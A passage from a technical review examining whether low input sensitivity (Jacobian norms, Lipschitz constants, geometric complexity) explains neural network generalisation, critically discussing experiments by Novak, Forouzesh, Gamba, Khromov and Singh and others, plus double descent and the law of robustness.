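By contrast, for data spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional ball, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* proves that the generalisation gap of stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, but that no guarantee covering all of them can improve on $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. Even at the faster rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data for $d=10$ and about $10^{15}$ times as much for $d=100$. For networks with small weights, which weight decay encourages, the gap shrinks at least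 as fast as about $n^{-1/4}$ in any dimension.

The reason is the loophole mentioned earlier: units with large weights that are active for only a few training examples. High-dimensional inputs allow many such units. The shell occupying the outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 65 per cent of the ball's volume in ten dimensions and 99.997 per cent in a hundred. A plane can cut off a small cap near the surface that contains very few data points, and the number of separate caps that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper calls the result "neural shattering".

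This also happens in training. The paper reports an experiment with 2,048 units and 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, each unit ended up active for at most about 10 per cent of the examples, and the mean squared error was 1.105, close to the variance of the noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, all the units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The comparison changes two settings at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it shows that a flat minimum can have a high error.

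Whether low-dimensional data help depends on their shape. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows that for data on a collection of flat $m$-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, however many input coordinates there are. But when the data lie on the surface of a sphere, a network can fit them perfectly and still satisfy the stability condition. Liang and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on how easily planes can separate small groups of data points from the rest.

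A circle in the plane is an extreme case because a straight line can separate any point on it from all the others, even though the circle is one-dimensional. A network can therefore fit random labels of ±1 on 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 by using one ReLU unit per point, active at no other training point. If we scale each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to make the minimum as flat as possible, the unit's squared parameter gradient is about 2.8 at its own point and zero at the others. Averaged over the training set, this adds only 0.0028 to the curvature, while a learning rate of 0.1 allows up to 20, so the network memorises the random labels at a very flat minimum.

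The network is, however, very sensitive to its input. The line cuts off a cap only 0.00002 deep, and the output must rise from 0 to 1 within that depth, so the input gradient at each training point has a length of at least 50,000. Flatness does not limit this gradient because the first-layer weights are also very large. These counterexamples are therefore evidence against inferring low test error from flatness, but not against the idea that less sensitive networks make fewer errors.

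### The nearest-neighbour comparison

The nearest-neighbour method challenges that idea more directly. It gives each new image the label of the closest training image. Arguments based on nearness apply to this method at least as well as to a trained convolutional network, yet it does far worse than the network on photographs if we measure closeness by the distance between pixel values.

In the basic argument, the nearest-neighbour prediction at $x$ is $f^*(x_i)$, so its error is at most $C^*\delta$. The network's bound is $(C+C^*)\delta$, which is never smaller. The nearest-neighbour function is also constant around almost every input, so its input gradient is zero there.

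The network has no advantage in margin over the nearest-neighbour method either. Suppose the closest two training images from different classes are a distance $D$ apart. Any classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the two images has a margin of at most $D/2$. The nearest-neighbour method gives every training image a margin of at least $D/2$, so no classifier that fits the training data can have a larger smallest margin or get a better guarantee from the margin bound.

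These arguments therefore cannot explain why networks do better, so smoothness in pixel space cannot be the whole explanation of their success. Sensitivity might still distinguish good networks from bad ones.

Equal distances in pixel space can correspond to very different changes in what an image shows, and the arguments don't account for this. Take a 32-by-32 image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between 0 and 1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel changes all 1,024 values and moves the image a distance of 32, the largest possible for images of this size with values between 0 and 1. Changing a 3-by-3 patch moves the image at most 3, even if the patch contains the only detail that matters for the label. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it can respond similarly to the original and shifted stripes, while the nearest-neighbour method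 treats them as completely different.

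## Do less sensitive networks do better on test data?

The theoretical guarantees are too weak to settle the third claim for real images, but researchers can test it by training many networks and checking whether the less sensitive ones make fewer errors. Novak and colleagues did this with 335,671 fully connected networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers. The networks also differed in activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the scale of the initial weights, and some were trained on random labels.

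Most of the comparisons include only networks that correctly classified every training image on CIFAR-10 (2,160 networks) or at least 99.9 per cent of them on CIFAR-100 (2,097 networks). This excludes networks that are insensitive because they have learned nothing. The sample is unbalanced because small networks were more likely to be trained, and the few networks with 65,536 units per layer all had a depth of 2.

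### What Novak and colleagues found

They first examined how their main measure, the Jacobian norm of the probabilities, varies within a single network. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times, moved the input around an ellipse through three training digits, and averaged the results. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit. It stayed level along random ellipses, which don't pass near real digits. The network was also more stable between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes.

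A trained network is very confident at its training points, and confidence alone makes the probability Jacobian small. But the number of region crossings, which does not depend on the softmax, was also lower near the training data, so the network was closer to linear there. This compares different inputs to one network, so it does not yet show that less sensitive networks have lower test errors.

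The next experiment compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting:

| Better generaliser | Worse generaliser | Lower Jacobian norm | Fewer region crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Random labels | True labels | True labels |
| Data augmentation | No augmentation | Augmentation | Augmentation |
| ReLU | HardSigmoid, which is flat at both ends | ReLU | ReLU |
| Mini-batches | Full batch | Mini-batches | No clear relation |

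In all four comparisons, the setting that improved generalisation also tended to lower the Jacobian norm. The ReLU result is the most surprising, because one might expect a network to be less sensitive when its activation function flattens out.

Two of the comparisons are harder to interpret than they look. The full-batch networks used L-BFGS instead of SGD, so these pairs differ in training algorithm as well as batch size. In the augmentation pairs, few of the augmented networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the original training images, so Novak and colleagues dropped that requirement. They did check that augmentation raised test accuracy and did not just narrow the gap by lowering training accuracy. But augmentation trains a network to give the same answer for shifted and flipped copies of an image, so it would probably lower sensitivity even if lower sensitivity is not why test accuracy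 improves.

When they compared networks across all settings at once, those with a higher Jacobian norm tended to have a larger generalisation gap on every dataset they tried. They present this in scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the relationship is hard to compare with later results. Training loss predicted the gap poorly. The network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some networks that generalised worse.

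Two other measures, the number of region crossings and the logit Jacobian, did less well. The number of region crossings did not generally correlate with the gap across networks of different sizes. Novak and colleagues give no figures for the logit Jacobian.

Finally, they took five networks per dataset and plotted the Jacobian norm at each of 1,000 test images against the cross-entropy loss. The networks misclassified most of the images with the highest norms, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

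### Why the result for single images is partly built in

The softmax produces much of this pattern by itself. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$, and let $f_j$ be the logits. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla_x p_y = p_y\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(\nabla_x f_y-\nabla_x f_j) = p_y(1-p_y)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the average of the differences $\nabla_x f_y-\nabla_x f_j$ over the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. In terms of the cross-entropy loss $l$, $p_y=e^{-l}$ and

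$$\|\nabla_x p_y\| = e^{-l}(1-e^{-l})\,\|g\|.$$

Novak and colleagues derive approximate bounds of the same form by assuming that the logit gradients have about the same size for every class and every input. If $\|g\|$ varies little, the sensitivity of the correct class's probability depends almost entirely on the loss:

| Probability of correct class | Loss | $e^{-l}(1-e^{-l})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
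| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

Confident answers give small norms whether they are right or wrong, which explains why some misclassified images have very small norms. The full Jacobian also has a row for each of the other classes, so its norm is large whenever two classes compete. At most one of the two can be correct, and sometimes neither is, which helps explain why the images with the highest norms are mostly misclassified.

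The same effect can influence comparisons between networks. Suppose two classifiers have equally steep logits, with $\|g\|=1$ everywhere. Classifier A gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on 95 per cent of test images and is undecided between two classes on the other 5 per cent. Classifier B is undecided on 20 per cent and as confident as A on the rest. The average of $\|\nabla_x p_y\|$ is then about 0.013 for A and 0.051 for B. If each gets half of its undecided images wrong, their test errors are 2.5 and 10 per cent. The Jacobian norm ranks them correctly, but only because B is undecided more often.

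A confident network might also look insensitive only because its logits are large, since enlarging the logits lowers both the training loss and the probability Jacobian at most points. If this had produced the correlation with the gap, training loss should have predicted the gap too, and it did not. The share of undecided test images could still explain the correlation, which would fit the finding that the logit Jacobian predicted the gap less well.

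### Output variance and test loss

Forouzesh and colleagues extended the comparison to convolutional networks. Their sensitivity measure, $S$, is the variance of the change in a network's average logit when noise is added to the input. In their main experiment, they trained versions of the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until the training loss was close to zero. They then measured $S$ and the cross-entropy loss on the full test set, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averaged over ten runs. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between $S$ and test loss was 0.97.

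Changes that lowered the test loss usually lowered $S$ too. These included batch normalisation (which rescales the activations inside the network), dropout (which switches off random units during training), max-pooling and better initial weights. A convolutional network also had a lower $S$ and test loss than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, about 450,000.

The correlations were weaker among VGG and ResNet models with test accuracies of up to 87 per cent:

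| Correlation with test loss | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance under noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.414 | 0.116 |

Their output variance was also more than ten times faster to compute than the Jacobian norm.

Forouzesh and colleagues offer a theory of why $S$ should predict the loss. They approximate the cross-entropy by the square root of half the mean squared error of the probabilities. They split the squared error into bias, which is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, and variance, which is how much predictions from individual runs vary around that average. They drop the bias because the training loss is near zero.

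To estimate the variance, they use the fact that a ReLU network without biases computes its output by multiplying the input by the input gradient. The same gradient multiplies any small noise in the input. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the variance of the output between runs is therefore proportional to $S$. For $K$ classes, inputs with mean square $\sigma_x^2$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the result is

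$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma^2}\,S}.$$

Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude, and several of its steps are doubtful. The weights of a trained network are not independent random numbers. A training loss near zero does not make the bias small on test data, because the average of many networks trained on 1,000 photographs would still misclassify many new ones. The first step also assumes a confident network, while a later step approximates the softmax around logits of zero, where every class has the same probability.

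The formula predicts that the loss grows like the square root of $S$, but the scale of the logits alone could produce this relationship. Multiplying all the logits by $c$ multiplies $S$ by $c^2$ and the loss on a confidently misclassified image by about $c$. Networks that made the same decisions but had different logit scales would therefore lie close to the predicted line.

The logit scale varied enormously in some of these experiments. For fully connected networks that start from standard normal weights, Forouzesh and colleagues derive

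$$S=\frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^M\sigma^2$$

before training, where $D$ is the number of inputs and $M$ the number of hidden layers, each with $H$ units. On CIFAR-10 with four hidden layers and their noise level, increasing the width from 100 to 500 units raises $S$ from about $2\times10^7$ to $10^{10}$. They found that $S$ before training also predicted the test loss after training. An untrained network has learned nothing about the images, but it does have a logit scale.

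$S$ is also a flawed measure of a classifier's sensitivity because it depends only on the average of the logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change $S$ by any amount while leaving every prediction unchanged. $S$ can therefore be related to the loss only indirectly, for example because networks with large logits tend to have a large average logit too.

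In one test, the relationship between sensitivity and accuracy had the opposite sign. Forouzesh and colleagues compared four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, before and after temperature scaling. This scaling divides all of a network's logits by a constant to make its confidence match its accuracy, and it does not change which class the network predicts.

| Correlation | Before temperature scaling | After |
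|---|---|---|
| $S$ and test loss | 0.958 | 0.841 |
| $S$ and share of wrong answers | −0.757 | 0.087 |

Before scaling, the more sensitive networks had higher losses but made fewer mistakes. After scaling, sensitivity was practically unrelated to the number of mistakes. These results come from only one small group of networks, but they show that sensitivity can correlate with test loss even when less sensitive networks don't classify more images correctly.

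Their regression experiment is more convincing. They trained fully connected networks of different widths and depths to predict house prices in Boston from features such as the local crime rate. Networks with a higher $S$ again had larger test errors. These networks have only one output, so $S$ measures the sensitivity of the prediction itself, and a network cannot rescale its output without worsening its fit to the prices.

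### Training points and test points

Where one measures sensitivity matters a great deal for an explanation of generalisation. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) tracked the gradient of the loss with respect to the input during training, at both training and test points. They trained four combinations of dataset and convolutional architecture, using three architectures in all, each with small and large batches and with several forms of regularisation.

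At test points, the size of the gradient tracked the generalisation gap in all four combinations of network and dataset. At training points, it did not track the gap in three of them: VGGNet on CIFAR-10, and Network in Network and DenseNet on CIFAR-100. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the gradient at training points gradually shrank while the gap grew.

This contrast follows largely from the choice of measure. Since $l=-\ln p_y$, the earlier formula gives

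$$\|\nabla_x l\| = (1-p_y)\,\|g\|.$$

The loss gradient is tiny at confidently fitted training points, even where the logits are steep, because $1-p_y$ is close to 0 there. At test points, $1-p_y$ is close to 1 for every image that the network confidently gets wrong. If $\|g\|$ is 2 everywhere, a confident network with a 10 per cent test error has an average loss gradient of about 0.2 at test points, and one with a 30 per cent error has about 0.6. The test gradient would therefore correlate with the generalisation gap even if the networks were equally steep.

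Yoshida and Miyato also followed networks during training. Many quantities rise together as a network trains, so a correlation over time is weaker evidence than one between finished networks.

Any measure that works can be used to detect test error, even one that uses the test labels, but a measure that explains test error must not already include the number of mistakes. The loss gradient at test points does include it, because it is computed from the test labels. The probability Jacobian at test points needs no labels, but it partly reflects how often the network is undecided, which is closely related to how often it is wrong. A measure on the logits at training points, such as geometric complexity, avoids both problems, although it still depends on the logit scale.

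For logit measures, it may matter less whether sensitivity is measured at training or test points. In the networks that Forouzesh and colleagues trained on 6,000 MNIST images, the correlation between $S$ at training points and $S$ at test points was 0.9999. Fitting the training images had not made the average logit noticeably flatter around them than around new images. But $S$ reflects little about a classifier's decisions, so this result does not show that the differences between logits behave in the same way.

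### Transformers and recent vision models

Recent experiments on transformers mostly measure sensitivity by whether the network's decision changes, which does not depend on the logit scale. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) add noise to one image patch at a time and record how often the predicted class changes. By this measure, vision transformers were less sensitive than fully connected and convolutional networks. The difference was smaller when the noise covered the whole image, so it depends partly on the kind of perturbation.

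Vasudeva and colleagues relate low sensitivity mainly to accuracy on corrupted images rather than ordinary test images. Their closest evidence on ordinary generalisation comes from a transformer learning modular addition, a task that can show grokking, where test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Sensitivity kept falling after the training loss stopped improving, so a better fit to the training data doesn't fully explain the fall.

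Some evidence also comes from language. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) measured how often changing a word changed a model's judgement of whether a sentence was positive or negative. Among transformers, LSTMs (an older type of network for sequences) and RoBERTa (a pretrained language model), more sensitive models had larger generalisation gaps. RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate than the models trained from scratch, but it had also learned from far more text, which could explain both differences.

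*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the predicted class changes. As a fully connected network trained on MNIST for ten epochs, these distances grew along with test accuracy. The correlation, again measured over training time, was between 0.994 and 0.998 in three runs.

The paper also draws straight lines to each test image from training images of the class that the network predicts for it, and measures the share of lines along which the network predicts that class throughout. The share was over 80 per cent on standard datasets but only 17 to 24 per cent in networks trained on random labels. This agrees with Novak and colleagues' comparison of true and random labels, and the measure does not rely on the softmax. However, misclassified test images also had high shares, so a high share does not show that a particular prediction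 is right.

Low sensitivity at a single input is not necessarily a good sign either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and classes 40 to 97 per cent of the test items as insensitive to noise in the image. It treats this as a possible sign that the model is not using the image. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same items, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.55, so sensitivity at an input depends on the input as well as the network.

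*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that accuracy on perturbed images fell roughly linearly with how much the perturbations changed the model's internal representation. This may help predict how much blur or frost will reduce a model's accuracy, but it does not show that less sensitive models are more accurate on clean images.

A single number for sensitivity can also miss important differences between modern networks, because two networks with the same overall sensitivity may respond to quite different features of an image. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, made the activation functions smoother in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while sensitivity to broad, gradual changes barely changed, from 3.28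 to 3.22. An overall measure of output change stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

The Jacobian's more basic limit in these models is that it describes only extremely small changes to the input. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, tested seven image encoders, including convolutional networks and transformers. They added random perturbations of increasing size and recorded the size at which the encoder's response first differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10 per cent, in magnitude or direction. The median was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, depending on the encoder, where one gray level is one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. For comparison, rounding an image to whole gray levels typically introduces an error of 0.29 gray levels.

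Two different photographs usually differ by many gray levels, so in such a model a small Jacobian norm at a training image cannot by itself guarantee a similar output at a test image. The norm could still correlate with test error across networks if the outputs of networks with small Jacobians also tend to change slowly over larger distances. For random perturbations, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the response first exceeded the linear prediction and then fell below it as the perturbation grew, so the Jacobian norm can underestimate or overestimate the response.

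## Does sensitivity explain why larger networks can generalise better?

Larger networks often do better on new data even when smaller ones already fit the training set. However, as a network gets wider, its test error may fall, rise to a peak near the smallest width at which it fits all its training data (the interpolation threshold), and then fall again. This pattern is called double descent. If input sensitivity explains generalisation, it should also be high near the threshold and fall as networks get wider still.

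Linear regression shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose there are $n = 100$ training inputs with $p$ coordinates each, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the labels are pure noise with mean zero and variance 1. The best prediction is then zero everywhere. We fit $f(x) = w \cdot x$ by least squares. If many values of $w$ fit exactly, we take the shortest, which is where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. The input gradient is $w$, and its average squared length is

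$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w\|^2 = \frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ for } p < n-1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|w\|^2 = \frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ for } p > n+1.$$

This is about 1 for $p = 50$, 98 for $p = 98$, 100 for $p = 102$, 1 for $p = 200$ and 0.11 for $p = 1{,}000$. The fit adds exactly this amount to the mean squared test error, so sensitivity and error peak together. When $p = n$, only one $w$ fits the data, and it may be very long. When $p > n$, many do, and gradient descent finds the shortest. The example has no first descent in test error because the data contain no signal to learn.

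### Sensitivity across widths

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with widths from 1 to 128 (the standard width is 64), using three networks per width, and measured geometric complexity at the end of training. Like the test loss, geometric complexity followed a double descent curve, and it fell as networks grew beyond the critical range of widths. Plotting test loss against geometric complexity gave a rough, noisy U shape.

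The plot of loss against geometric complexity is U-shaped, so the two do not rise and fall together at every width. The left arm must come from networks with low geometric complexity and high loss, presumably the narrowest ones, which cannot fit the data well. This agrees with the earlier point that low sensitivity can be a good sign only among networks that fit their training data.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured the root-mean-square spectral norm of the logit Jacobian at the training points. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s with a fixed learning rate and no explicit regularisation, and randomly changed up to 20 per cent of the training labels. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels, the threshold was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets. The norm rose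 with width up to the threshold and fell beyond it. The same happened in vision transformers, and when they measured the norm at test images or on random noise, so beyond the threshold wider networks were less sensitive even far from the data.

Khromov and Singh found this pattern in both their lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant when they trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100.

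Two results suggest that the lower sensitivity of wider networks is not due only to smaller logits. Khromov and Singh saw similar curves with a squared loss, under which a network cannot rescale its outputs without worsening its fit. In their 2022 work on the input gradient of the loss, Gamba and colleagues altered copies of the training images slightly by removing fine detail. The share of copies to which the network gave the training label kept rising with width, and this share does not depend on the scale of the logits. Below the threshold, it rose partly because the networks were still learning to fit the original images. Beyond the threshold, the rise is evidence that the networks' decisions became more stable.

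It is harder to show that lower sensitivity causes the second descent, because other quantities follow a similar curve. In the 2023 experiments by Gamba and colleagues, the curvature of the loss and the distance most layers' weights had moved from their starting values also peaked near the threshold. The widest networks fitted the data in fewer epochs, after which their sensitivity nearly levelled off. Networks near the threshold took far longer, and their sensitivity kept rising as they fitted the last images. Low sensitivity might therefore be a by-product of fitting the data easily.

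Khromov and Singh offer a theoretical link through the variance of predictions between training runs with different random seeds. Let $\bar{C}_\zeta$ be the average Lipschitz constant of the individual networks, and $\bar{C}$ the Lipschitz constant of their average prediction. The variance, averaged over test inputs, is at most

$$3\big(\bar{C}^2 + \bar{C}_\zeta^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

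This is a loose upper bound. If both constants are 1 and the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image have mean zero and variance 1, the first term is about 18,000, even though a prediction that always lies between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25.

### Smooth fits to wrong labels

Widening a network can also lower its sensitivity without improving its predictions. In 2022, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with random labels for all the images. Beyond the threshold, wider networks again had a flatter loss around the training images, but their test accuracy stayed near chance. A flat loss does not guarantee flat logits, but Khromov and Singh found that the logits of very wide networks fitted to random labels also had a lower Lipschitz constant than those of narrower ones.

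In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues changed 80 per cent of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and left the other classes alone. As the networks got wider, the loss became flatter around both correctly and wrongly labelled images. The test error showed double descent for the unchanged classes but not for the corrupted ones.

Both results make sense if a smooth network extends each training label to similar images, which helps when the label is right and hurts when it is wrong. When 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the predictions of networks near the threshold change sharply even around correctly labelled images, while those of much wider networks change smoothly around all the images. The wider networks are therefore more accurate near correctly labelled images and less accurate near mislabelled ones. Gamba and colleagues found that wide networks confidently repeated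 the wrong labels on altered copies of the mislabelled images. This differs from a common picture based on polynomial regression, in which a large model fits each wrong label with a narrow spike that barely changes its other predictions.

### The law of robustness

There is also a theoretical reason why small networks cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ training examples with $d$ input coordinates and labels between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the noise in the labels. If a function with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

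$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The law requires some noise in the labels, so that a training error below $\sigma^2$ means the function has fitted part of the noise. The parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must have a limited effect on the function. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within roughly $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its average for most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 have this property.

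The main idea of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, each ±1, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Because the function is nearly constant over most of the input space, it cannot equal 1 on one large region and −1 on another. At least one of these two regions has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. For the function to fit the data, about half the examples must land in that region, so the probability that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. With $N$ functions to choose from, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. A family with $p$ parameters behaves like a finite set with $\ln N$ of about $p$, up to a logarithmic factor, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

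For CIFAR-10, $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about 154 million. With $\varepsilon/\sigma = 1$, the formula gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of about 12 for a network with a million parameters and about 1 for one with 150 million. These values assume images scaled to a length of about 1. If pixel values are instead scaled to have variance 1, the images are $\sqrt{d}$ times as long and the minimum becomes $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is 0.22 for a million parameters.

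The figures 12 and 1 are only rough guides because photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension instead, and cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. Using that value for CIFAR-10 lowers the minimum for a million parameters from 12 to 1.4.

The proven constants are also small. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs and a million parameters, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.01, even with the most favourable values of the other quantities. The paper also extends the law to inputs with heavier tails. The original rate then holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For much larger networks, the minimum Lipschitz constant can be lower by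 a factor of about $\sqrt{n/p}$. With 150 million parameters, the minimum would fall from about 1 to 0.02, again ignoring constants.

The limit on the size of the parameters matters too, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the size of their weights, when the inputs are Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere. Each ReLU unit in these networks creates a crease where the slope changes abruptly, and creases in different places cannot cancel. If the Lipschitz constant is $L$, no crease can change the slope by more than $2L$. The Lipschitz constant therefore limits how many different functions the network can compute, even if its weights are huge.

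These results give only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so they don't show that large networks are smooth. A network with a billion parameters can still be far steeper than that minimum. A 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues, cited by Peter, examined random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the output layer learns. These models remained sensitive at every size by the measure used in the analysis. Size therefore makes a smooth fit possible, but whether training produces one depends on the model and the algorithm.

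A smooth fit may also be useless on new data. Bubeck and Sellke show that about $nd$ parameters are enough to smoothly fit any labels for $n$ points on a high-dimensional unit sphere, where $d$ is the dimension. Their function has a bump at each training point, which matches the label in height and falls to zero within a distance of 1. Random points on such a sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so the function is zero at almost every new input.

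The law also cannot explain the fall in geometric complexity with width, because it limits the steepest slope, not the average one. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Without label noise, a small network might already fit the data smoothly, so the law would give no reason to prefer a larger one. Yet Gamba and colleagues observed double descent on CIFAR-100 without adding wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively suggest treating as noise the part of a task that good models still get wrong.

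### Why label noise seems to have opposite effects

Novak and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels are more sensitive than networks trained on true labels, but Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity falls as the share of wrong labels rises. The two experiments differ in several ways, and a third, by Khromov and Singh, helps to reconcile their results.

| Study | Measure | Labels | Time of measurement | Effect of more noise |
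|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | Jacobian norm of the probabilities at test points | All true or all random | After fitting the training data | Higher |
| Dherin and colleagues | Squared Jacobian norm of the logits at training points | 0 to 25 per cent wrong | At the highest test accuracy | Lower |
| Khromov and Singh | Largest Jacobian spectral norm at training points | 0 to 100 per cent shuffled | After training | Higher, then lower |

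Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10. As they shuffled more labels, the Lipschitz constant rose until the network could no longer fit the noise, then fell. They explain the fall with a simple case. If the labels are random ±1 values and the network cannot memorise them, its best prediction under a squared loss is 0 everywhere, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.

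The networks in the experiment by Dherin and colleagues may have been in a similar position for a different reason. They were large enough to memorise, but at the highest test accuracy they had probably not yet fitted many of the wrong labels. A network that has learned the classes but not the individual errors should be less confident when there are more errors. Suppose a share $q$ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. The cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of $1-q$ and each other class $q/9$. The true class's logit exceeds the others by

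$$\ln\frac{9(1-q)}{q},$$

which is 5.1 for 5 per cent wrong labels and 3.3 for 25 per cent. If the logits shrink in this proportion and nothing else changes, geometric complexity falls by almost 60 per cent.

Memorising has the opposite effect. A network that fits a wrongly labelled image has to change its answer between that image and similar, correctly labelled ones, which requires steep logits. This would explain the higher sensitivity that Novak and colleagues found. Their measure can also be high because a network is undecided on many test images, but that indecision cannot explain the rise in logit sensitivity that Khromov and Singh found at training points.

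The time of measurement can therefore explain the apparent conflict, but not why geometric complexity fell. Dherin and colleagues attribute the fall to pressure on the parameter gradients, but lower confidence would also reduce geometric complexity. Dividing geometric complexity by the squared size of the logits would help to separate the two explanations, because it would remove a fall caused only by lower confidence. It is also unclear why very wide networks memorise random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. The law of robustness allows this but does not explain why training produces it.

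### Depth

Networks can also grow by adding layers, but Bubeck and Sellke's law gives little reason to expect deeper networks to be smoother. For a network with $D$ layers, their minimum becomes about $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which is lower for a deeper network with the same number of parameters. However, this dependence on depth almost disappears unless the product of the layers' spectral norms is extremely large.

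*On residual network depth* looks at residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input $z$ and outputs $z + \lambda F(z)$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Expanding a stack of $n$ blocks gives

$$z + \lambda\sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j}F_j'(z)F_i(z) + \dots$$

There are $n$ terms with one factor of $\lambda$ and $n(n-1)/2$ terms with two. The output of a deep network can therefore become very large unless $\lambda$ is small or normalisation layers limit the output's size.

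The paper reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 using a network with 16 blocks and a correction strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.25. Training diverged at larger values. With $\lambda = 0$, the network could not fit its training data. As $\lambda$ increased, test accuracy rose, while geometric complexity at the highest test accuracy first rose and then fell, meaning that the network became steeper and then smoother. This resembles the pattern for width.

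To explain the fall, the paper shows that the first-order effect of $\lambda$ on geometric complexity can be negative. But the formula holds the functions $F_i$ fixed as $\lambda$ changes, whereas in the experiment a new network was trained for each value of $\lambda$. The formula therefore does not predict which of the trained networks will be smoother.

The experiment also varied the strength of the blocks while keeping their number fixed. A separate test varied depth, using $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and no normalisation. Test accuracy was 88.0 per cent with 10 layers, 89.0 per cent with 100 and 86.8 per cent with 1,000, although the deepest network had half as many channels per layer. The paper does not report geometric complexity for these networks, so the results do not show whether extra depth lowers sensitivity.

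## Does the correlation survive fair comparisons with other measures?

Novak and colleagues compared thousands of networks trained in different ways and found that the less sensitive ones generalise better. A correlation over such a pool can mislead, because one training setting may change both sensitivity and test error.

| Layers | Learning rate | Sensitivity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
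| 2 | 0.01 | 9 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 6 | 15% |
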